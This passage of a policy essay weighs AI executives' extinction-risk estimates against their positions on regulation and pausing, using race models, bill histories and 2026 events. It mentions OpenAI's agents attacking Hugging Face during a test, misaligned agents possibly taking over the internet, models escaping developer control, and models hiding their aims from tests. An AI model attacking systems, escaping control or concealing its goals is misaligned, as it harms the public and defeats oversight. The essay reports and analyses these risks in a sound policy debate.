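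Nobody can meet such an obligation after an extinction, so an AI company has to meet it in advance. It has to tell people plainly what danger they face and what it doesn't know, because they had no choice about bearing the risk. By that measure, Anthropic's reports on its own failures count in its favor, and the gaps in METR's published evidence need a strong justification. An AI company also has to keep taking reasonable steps to reduce the risk after it has become safer than its rivals.

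Anthropic needs a great deal of money to stay at the frontier, and if its presence there lowers the risk, that helps justify raising the money. Its founders and investors may be entitled to their private wealth on other grounds, but they can't claim that making the world safer requires it.

The backpacker also loses his excuse if a rescue party reaches the cabin and he sends it away so that he can keep burning the furniture, because he can no longer say that he had no choice. Similarly, a company that races because its rivals are careless has to welcome any reasonable arrangement that would make all of them careful, even if the company would lose its lead.

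## Do these odds require support for binding regulation?

An executive who says he would slow down if his rivals did too is describing a problem that law can ease. He can't get a slower and safer race by acting alone, but a rule that binds every company removes his stated reason for not slowing down. He therefore has to support some such rule or explain why none would work, though he doesn't have to support every proposed bill.

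Amodei has made much the same argument, writing that even if most companies operate safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Voluntary promises fail in this case because the most reckless company is also the least likely to keep them.

The other defences also support binding regulation, though less directly. An executive who defends his work by saying his company is safer than its rivals wants careless rivals to become careful. A legal requirement would achieve that more reliably than his example, though it would also weaken his own reason for building frontier models. An executive who thinks the benefits of AI justify a 25 percent risk may not want to slow down at all. But he should still prefer the same benefits at a lower risk, so he has reason to back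 rules that make AI safer without delaying it much, such as requirements for testing and better security.

None of this applies to someone who thinks AI is nearly harmless and has never blamed his rivals. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has said he never worried about the technology, could oppose every AI safety bill without contradicting himself, though he might be wrong about the danger.

### Objections to one bill and objections to all of them

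Legislators can write bad rules, especially for a technology they don't yet understand. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks, so Anthropic asked only for transparency. That was a fair reason to postpone detailed rules, but not indefinitely. In the same essay, he concludes that the risks "are clearly here" and calls for binding regulation.

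At the odds he gives, even a clumsy law may be worth having. A law that lowered the chance of extinction from 25 to 24 percent would save 83 million people in expectation. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI would have prevented every death, the law would have to delay it by nearly 17 months before as many lives were lost. If the law had only an even chance of working, that delay would be about eight months. But some drafting errors would make AI more dangerous. If a law heavily fined companies for every incident they reported, they would look for fewer incidents. An executive is right to oppose a bill like that, and he can show that he objects only to the drafting by proposing better wording.

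A more serious difficulty is that an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Whether this defeats the case for the law depends on how much of the American lead the law would give up. Suppose, for illustration, that the outcome depends only on who builds superintelligence first, and that the risk of extinction is 25 percent if an American company does so and 40 percent if a Chinese company does. If a Chinese company has a 10 percent chance of being first, the total risk is 26.5 percent. A law that cut the American risk to 20 percent would lower the total unless it raised the chance of a Chinese company being first to 32.5 percent or more.

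AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* points out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to imitate and less to steal. Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and would stop China from using data centers remotely. Competition with China could justify opposing a law that held American companies back for years, but it gives little reason to oppose safety tests or incident reports.

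When Amodei proposed binding rules in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Licensing can have this effect if established companies help write requirements that newcomers can't meet. Amodei replied to critics of his policy record in a December 2026 post on X, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) carries in full in Chinese. He says he read up on the economics of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, and decided that critics were applying the idea to AI in ways that made almost no sense. He is hardly neutral, but his June proposal covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which would spare most newcomers. Entrenchment is therefore a reason to amend a bill. Somewhat weaker competition seems minor compared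 with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, except to someone who fears, as Altman does, that a single company could use AI to gain enormous power.

Executives may also distrust the government that would hold regulatory power. Anthropic has particular reason to, since the White House forced two of its models offline in June 2026. But the White House used existing national security authority, which opposing new legislation wouldn't remove. A statute that defined the grounds for blocking a model and allowed an appeal might restrain officials more than no statute would. Some rules are also harder to abuse than others. AI Futures considers limits on how companies divide their computing power fairly safe from abuse, because they would apply equally to every frontier company. Rules that depend on an assessor's judgment of each company's risk would give a government more room to punish a company it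 disliked.

An executive can't defend building superintelligence by arguing that a government is too corrupt or incompetent to regulate AI at all. That argument would justify opposing every bill, but it would also be a strong reason not to build superintelligence within that government's reach.

An AI executive who finds a fatal flaw in one bill after another may be right each time. But if he can never name a rule he would accept, he can't credibly keep saying that he would slow down if everyone had to.

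### What the companies did when bills came up

OpenAI has moved away from supporting binding regulation. On 16 May 2023, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and answer in court for catastrophes. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. That would be a good objection if OpenAI had been pressing for a federal licensing law, but in March 2025 it proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership that would relieve companies of state rules, and on 8 May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

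He may have sincerely changed his mind, since Chinese models had improved a great deal. But if he says no gamble with humanity is acceptable, he should be able to explain what has replaced the license he once asked for.

Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 too. Musk backed it on 26 August 2024, even though it would have imposed requirements on his own company, xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

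Anthropic's part in SB 1047 is harder to judge, because Amodei wanted to change the bill to save it. By his account, he expected a veto unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and Anthropic was then too small to count as one. He spent several weeks on the text, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and tried to soften the opposition of the other companies, which still found the amended bill too strict. Anthropic then published a cautiously supportive letter, and Amodei called the governor. He also says one investor made Mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. Safety advocates attacked the company for weakening the bill, and Amodei thinks they helped the opponents of regulation by demanding too much.

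If he read the politics correctly, OpenAI, Google or Meta might have made the bill law just by dropping its opposition. Any of them would have had much more influence that way than by leaving the industry to its rivals, and would have given up far less. The defence "we backed the strongest bill that could pass" would also be weaker for these companies than for Anthropic, because their opposition kept a stronger bill from passing.

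California passed a milder law in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to get permission to release a model. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat companies as compliant if they followed certain federal or European arrangements. Amodei says Anthropic had supplied a stronger draft, which the bill's author softened so another large company could stay neutral. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois with SB 315 in 2026. Anthropic supported both. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

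The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is now at odds with other big companies over a stricter proposal in Massachusetts. The proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks. Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic has pushed for more than SB 53.

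A company can reasonably prefer one federal standard to fifty state ones, but if it wants the state laws gone before the federal standard exists, it is asking for no regulation. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation without any federal rules to replace it, and Amodei publicly opposed the ban that June. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk.

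Their money has also gone to opposite sides. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light regulation, started in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, so his donations do not establish the company's position, but they make its earlier support for licensing harder to believe. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

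### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump at the White House. It commits them to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and board scrutiny. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did not rule out later legislation, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

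The accord has some value, because companies that have agreed to outside audits can't easily claim later that audits are impractical. But they haven't accepted a penalty for refusing one. A company that breaks a moral promise keeps whatever lead it gains, and executives say they are racing because they fear a rival will do exactly that.

### The bill that leaked

In June 2026, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models like airliners. Qualified outsiders would have to test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

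On 16 October, Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

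Fifty casualties is a low threshold, but "imminent" is a very demanding one. An undated 25 percent chance that things go really badly doesn't meet it, and Hubinger's 10 percent within a decade probably doesn't either. Under the draft, the government therefore couldn't have acted on the danger that Anthropic's own people describe until a particular model was close to causing it.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills require independent evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI. But the FRONTIER Act sets standards for the evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and be paid by the companies they assess. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock expected such evaluators to compete by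 offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would not have to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to restrict a model than existing law does.

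Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. But he thinks Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from a government that had already targeted it.

The draft was also weaker than the essay it was meant to implement. In June, Amodei had wanted the government to authorize and inspect private evaluators and hold them to set standards. The draft had no such standards, and Commerce could never have introduced any.

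Anthropic explained the draft in different ways. In October, a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft left out things the company ultimately wanted and that its wording on state law was "not precise enough". In December, Amodei wrote that it was not even a first draft of a full bill, that its override of state law was too broad, and that he hadn't read it. He took responsibility for the mistakes. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the obvious reply that people take a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor is asking for. Amodei, who had read SB 1047 repeatedly over several weeks, says he didn't read this draft because it was never a serious attempt to pass a law. But Anthropic had sent it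 to Congress, and it set out when the government may stop a model that could kill people.

He argues for involving the courts because agencies with unlimited discretion often develop no disciplined procedure and end up approving too much, while agencies that must justify their decisions to a judge tend to be more rigorous. That is plausible, so a rule that sounds lenient may turn out to be strict. But the argument doesn't explain why the judge should have to weigh only the downsides of blocking a model.

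### The five principles of November 2026

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for a federal law, which go well beyond the draft.

A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. Covering internal use is important because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

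Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. After following a defined procedure, the government could block releases, internal use and even training if the risk was "unacceptable". This restores the licensing that the October draft lacked and drops the requirement that the danger be imminent.

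Every frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators and give them "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices, which would let them see how the company behaves between tests.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the shorter wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Still, if two extra years would cut a 25 percent risk by a tenth, at an even rate, a delay of 126 days would save about 36 million lives in expectation, and at most 21 million people would die during it. AI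 Futures suggests a much stricter limit, under which companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

The last principle is pacing, meaning the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei doesn't say how, so it is hard to know what the law would require of a company. In one version that AI Futures describes, each company would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

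Amodei adds that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz, who had condemned the October draft, strongly agrees with both points.

### How to tell whether support is real

A company may endorse a rule because it wants the rule, or because endorsing it is cheap. Four questions help to distinguish the two.

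Support for a rule is stronger evidence of commitment when the rule would constrain the speaker. Anthropic already gives METR the kind of access that the embedded evaluators would have, so that requirement would mostly bind its competitors. It may be a good rule, but Anthropic's support for it is weak evidence. Support for the speed limit is better evidence, because a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would slow Anthropic down considerably more than the 14-day wait it has adopted voluntarily.

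A rule that requires publishing a safety plan informs people about a danger but doesn't prevent it, because the rule can't stop a model. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, transparency can only be a first step, and Amodei now says so.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A fine that size would have little effect on a company that may soon be worth nearly $2 trillion. Much also depends on how officials apply the law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

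One test is whether a company lobbies for binding regulation even when that could hurt its business. A company can praise a strict federal bill at little risk if everyone expects a veto. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but the public affairs professor Steven Cohen told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

| Measure | Constrains its backers? | Can stop a model? | Enforceable? | Who backed it at a cost? |
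|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing proposal, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Never became law | Nobody; Altman rejected prior approval in 2025 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | Yes, through the courts | Vetoed | Musk and, cautiously, Anthropic |
| SB 53, 2025 | Slightly | No | Yes, by fines | Anthropic, at a modest cost |
| White House accord, 2026 | If they keep to it | Not against a company's will | No | Signing cost little |
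| Anthropic's leaked draft, 2026 | Yes | Only if a court finds imminent danger | If enacted | Anthropic circulated it privately |
| Five principles, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not yet a bill | Unknown until a bill is close to passing |

Amodei has promised that Anthropic will support state and federal bills according to how well they match the five principles, and that he will be deeply involved in the coming months. A state bill would test that promise better than a federal one because it is more likely to become law. The strongest test would be a bill that was likely to pass and would delay Anthropic's next model.

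## Do these odds require a pause?

A company can pause before any law requires it to, but people who call for "a pause" often don't say which kind they want. In a unilateral pause, a company stops making its models more capable whatever others do. In a conditional pause, it promises to stop if its rivals verifiably stop too. Pacing means deliberately slowing the gains in capability without halting development. Amodei asks for pacing, which he says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

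The same odds of extinction can support one kind of pause and not another. To be justified, a unilateral pause has to do some good even if everyone else keeps developing AI, whereas a pause conditional on others joining only has to be better than a race.

### Two companies

Suppose two companies are building superintelligence and, using invented numbers, the chance of extinction is 20 percent if both race, 18 percent if one stops and 2 percent if both stop. The first company to stop would save 166 million lives in expectation, and the second would save another 1.3 billion. At the break-even rate of about 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk per year of delay, stopping together would be worthwhile even if it delayed AI's cures by about 25 years.

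Whether the companies stop depends on what their executives want. In this model, an executive scores 1 if he survives level with his rival and 0 if he dies. If he races alone and survives, his lead raises his score above 1, and if he stops alone and survives, his score falls below 1 by the same amount. The table shows his expected score when that amount is 50 percent and when it is 10 percent.

| | Both race | Both stop | He races alone | He stops alone |
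|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that he survives | 80% | 98% | 82% | 82% |
| Score if a lead is worth 50% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.23 | 0.41 |
| Score if a lead is worth 10% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

If a lead is worth 50 percent, the executive and his rival are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 0.80, although each would have scored 0.98 if both had stopped.

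If a lead is worth only 10 percent, he should still race against a rival who races, but he should stop if his rival stops. This is an assurance game, in which each would stop if sure the other would too. Stopping is the better choice if he thinks his rival is at least 44 percent likely to stop. The game switches between the two kinds when a lead is worth about 20 percent.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyzes a similar game, in which players decide whether to let AI build better AI. It finds that the type of game depends largely on whether the players' risks add together. The game can be a prisoner's dilemma if they do, or a stag hunt (also called an assurance game) if a second player adds nothing to the danger.

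In the two-company example, one racing company creates 16 points of risk and the second adds only 2. If each added 9 points, the companies would no longer be in an assurance game. Each would race whatever the other did if a lead was worth more than about 10 percent, and otherwise would stop whatever the other did. So an executive who says his company's withdrawal would change little is describing the conditions in which companies that can trust one another are most likely to stop together.

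### Why a leader should make the offer

An executive has a strong reason to offer a conditional pause in either game, because he would die in the catastrophe too. If his rival refuses, he can go on racing and has lost almost nothing. If his rival accepts and both keep their word, his own chance of dying falls from 20 to 2 percent. The agreement needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, since each side would gain by cheating, while in an assurance game good evidence that the other side has stopped is enough.

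An executive could selfishly refuse a joint pause if he expected to win the race. But to make up for the extra danger, surviving the race would have to leave him at least 22.5 percent better off than the pause would. If he also cares about other people's lives, that gain would have to be even larger, because they would die in the catastrophe too but would benefit little from his being first.

The companies' own interests may favor going much more slowly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each care only about their own profits and survival. When they race, they get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they could choose one speed for all of them, they would take 69 months and face a 6 percent chance. Even if that shared speed could delay them by no more than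 a year, the chance would fall to 47 percent.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from someone else's scenario, so these results are illustrations of the incentives, not forecasts. In the model, companies would break a voluntary promise to go at the slower speed, because each would gain by speeding up again. One company slowing down alone also achieves much less than a rule for all three.

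### More rivals, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of a race between any number of teams to build AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, skill matters a lot and a team gains little by lowering s.

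A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one of n teams gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But its AI also becomes more dangerous, which matters in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

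s = μ / (e × n)

so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these risks.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
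| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in every column. However, if teams know only their own skill and skill matters enough, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is then likely to be skilled enough not to cut corners on safety. More knowledge also makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who can see a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

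With five teams, halving the enmity e lowers the risk from 60 to 20 percent if nobody knows anyone's skill, and from 67 to 45 percent if everyone does. An executive who sincerely fears extinction should feel little enmity toward most competitors, since he would survive a rival's success. He can consistently race hard against OpenAI for safety's sake only if he thinks OpenAI's AI is much more likely than his own to cause a disaster. The model leaves out such differences between teams, except those that come from how much safety each team chooses.

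The model contains no agreements, so its finding about knowledge may not count against verification. Once companies try to keep an agreement, secrecy becomes the problem. Gan reports that in related work hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Evaluators could perhaps avoid the difficulty by confirming that a company has stopped, without publishing how good its models are.

People in experiments behave somewhat like these teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The first result is a reason to doubt that a leader's rivals will be careful while they catch up. The second gives some support to conditional offers. But the participants weren't running companies, and no lives were at stake.

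### The letters of 2023 and July 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all the main developers, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree. Musk signed the letter and founded xAI the same year.

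Signing didn't commit Musk to stopping alone, because the letter asked everyone to pause. But he went beyond declining to stop when he added a competitor, xAI, which makes the race more dangerous in most versions of Armstrong's model. He could say that a joint pause was never going to happen and that he wanted a safer company in the race, but xAI's safety record makes this comparative safety defence hard to use.

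Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause, and compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026), in January 2026 he still considered slowing or stopping fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down.

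By July, many people in the industry wanted at least the ability to slow down. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

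The signatories asked for the option of slowing down but didn't call for anyone to use it yet. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This sounds like an assurance game, though people in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms for a slowdown without waiting for the government.

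### The essay of September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI progress had sped up since the summer and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

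His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

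Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The other two steps are conditional, and the first helps make them possible because companies can't trust a promise they can't check.

The other leaders responded quickly, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Within an hour Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and that evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz writes that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit evaluators. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

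Such statements could almost be enough in an assurance game, where each leader wants to stop if the others will, but they mean little in a prisoner's dilemma, because a leader who planned to race would say the same. OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model two weeks before Altman's post. The White House accord the companies signed later that month doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

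David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. That doesn't follow, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma may sincerely want a rule for everybody and still refuse to go first. But the dare was useful, because a company that gives something up to slow down is more believable when it asks others to slow down too.

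Zuckerberg and Huang disagreed with the slowdown itself. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Zuckerberg's argument that companies already have a strong incentive to align their agents, because nobody will want to use agents that don't do what they ask. He added that Meta had delayed its agent Muse over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to wait. Huang said that companies should pause if they notice a product is unsafe, but should otherwise "run as fast as they can". *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang also pressed Amodei at the White House about his warnings.

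Customers punish faults they can see, but they can't punish a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to operate without them, and most of the people a catastrophe would kill are not choosing between products. Huang's rule has a similar gap, because it works only if a company notices the danger while it can still act. Neither man has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 25 percent, so their position is at least consistent, but Musk and Amodei would have to give up their estimates to adopt it.

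### Six weeks

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models. Anthropic delayed it from November to January, by at least six weeks, because it had decided that these models required better alignment and security than it then had. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

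After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. It describes the wait as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

Some people doubted that the delay set Anthropic back much. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement to hide that it was racing, someone inside would probably say so. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could answer this better than either reader.

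The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though its forecasters think this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). In their model, the pretraining run is delayed by six weeks, but the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues. Presumably the company can then start the run in January with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

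The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, although it sounds like a smaller measure. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

If two extra years would remove a tenth of a 25 percent risk at an even rate, a three-day delay saves about 850,000 lives in expectation, while at most 490,000 people die during it. The gain is real, but it removes only a tiny part of the 10 to 25 percent risk Amodei estimates. The calculation also includes only the benefit of extra time. Amodei's stated purpose was to protect the model from theft and align it better, and if Anthropic succeeds, the benefit could be much larger than this estimate.

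The figures also show why companies hesitate to pause alone. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks, and the world would gain a few days. If all the leading companies stopped both training and research for six weeks, each could keep its place and the world would gain close to six weeks.

### Authoritarian states

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI before democracies do. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies have a large advantage in computing power and should mainly avoid wasting it.

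A pause within the United States would be technically feasible. AI Futures thinks the government could order one with almost no preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The remaining objection, about China, applies to an American pause that outlasts the US lead, but not to a pause that China joins.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between two countries in which the follower is about a year behind. The chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both race at full speed, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent if both do. On these figures the leader can get nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause by itself, but it can't pause for longer without being overtaken. If both pause for 24 months, the chance falls to 7 percent.

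All of this assumes that the danger ends when the first country safely reaches the most advanced AI. If the second country's development stays just as dangerous afterwards, the chance of catastrophe is still 79 percent after a 24-month joint pause. Anyone who wants to use the American lead for safety therefore has to explain how the first safe system would protect the world from a later unsafe one.

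Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. They think this would gain time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, they would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

They disagree with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. He thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while they think making it very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. They also start from worse odds. In an example from AI Futures, racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and strict American regulation lowers it to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan applies the same proportional cut to a 25 percent risk and gets 10 percent. So even at Amodei's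 odds, good domestic rules might leave more than 800 million expected deaths if the catastrophe were extinction, which is a strong reason to seek an agreement with China as well.

AI Futures' own earlier work offers an objection to pausing immediately. It holds that extra time is most valuable late in AI development, when the risks are higher and capable AI systems can help with safety research. A country that uses up its lead by pausing now won't have that lead later. On the other hand, negotiating a pause takes time, and the opportunity to agree on one may not last. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two equally advanced companies. Both pause while their AI is only slightly more capable than they can safely handle, but race once it is far more capable than that.

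The comparison with China can also justify almost any level of danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. An executive who uses this argument should say how bad he thinks it would be for China to lead in AI, compared with extinction. If he thinks it would be half as bad, he should accept at most half a percentage point of extra extinction risk for each percentage point that racing takes off the chance of China leading.

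Amodei wants an agreement with China, and he applauds the White House for steps toward a hotline for AI incidents. As ABC News reports, he thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, just as Cold War limits on missiles left each side with its deterrent. He could say the same about a short joint pause, which would leave the two countries in the same position relative to each other.

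### Lost benefits

Amodei's second reason against pausing is that AI will bring great benefits. This is a weaker argument against a short pause than against a permanent one. If the odds of extinction are 25 percent, a year's delay needs to remove only about 3 percent of the risk to save more lives than would be lost by postponing those benefits.

A remark he made at a conference in September weakens his own objection. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports him saying that, even if AI stopped improving, companies are using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of its possible value. If so, hospitals and laboratories could get 10 to 20 times as much out of the models they already have. Some cures may need stronger models, but a pause in training would leave plenty of useful work to do.

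### What would make Anthropic stop?

Amodei's third reason is that he believes safe AI is possible, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. It is hard to imagine evidence that would show safe AI to be impossible in principle. Researchers might prove that one alignment method can't work, but someone could always propose another.

The promise means more if "possible" refers to what the people now building AI can do in the time they are likely to have. Several things could count against that possibility. Anthropic's best methods might keep failing on stronger models, its researchers might find that models had learned to hide their aims from every test, or the company might come close to building superintelligence with no plan for aligning it. According to Hubinger, Anthropic was in that last position in September 2026.

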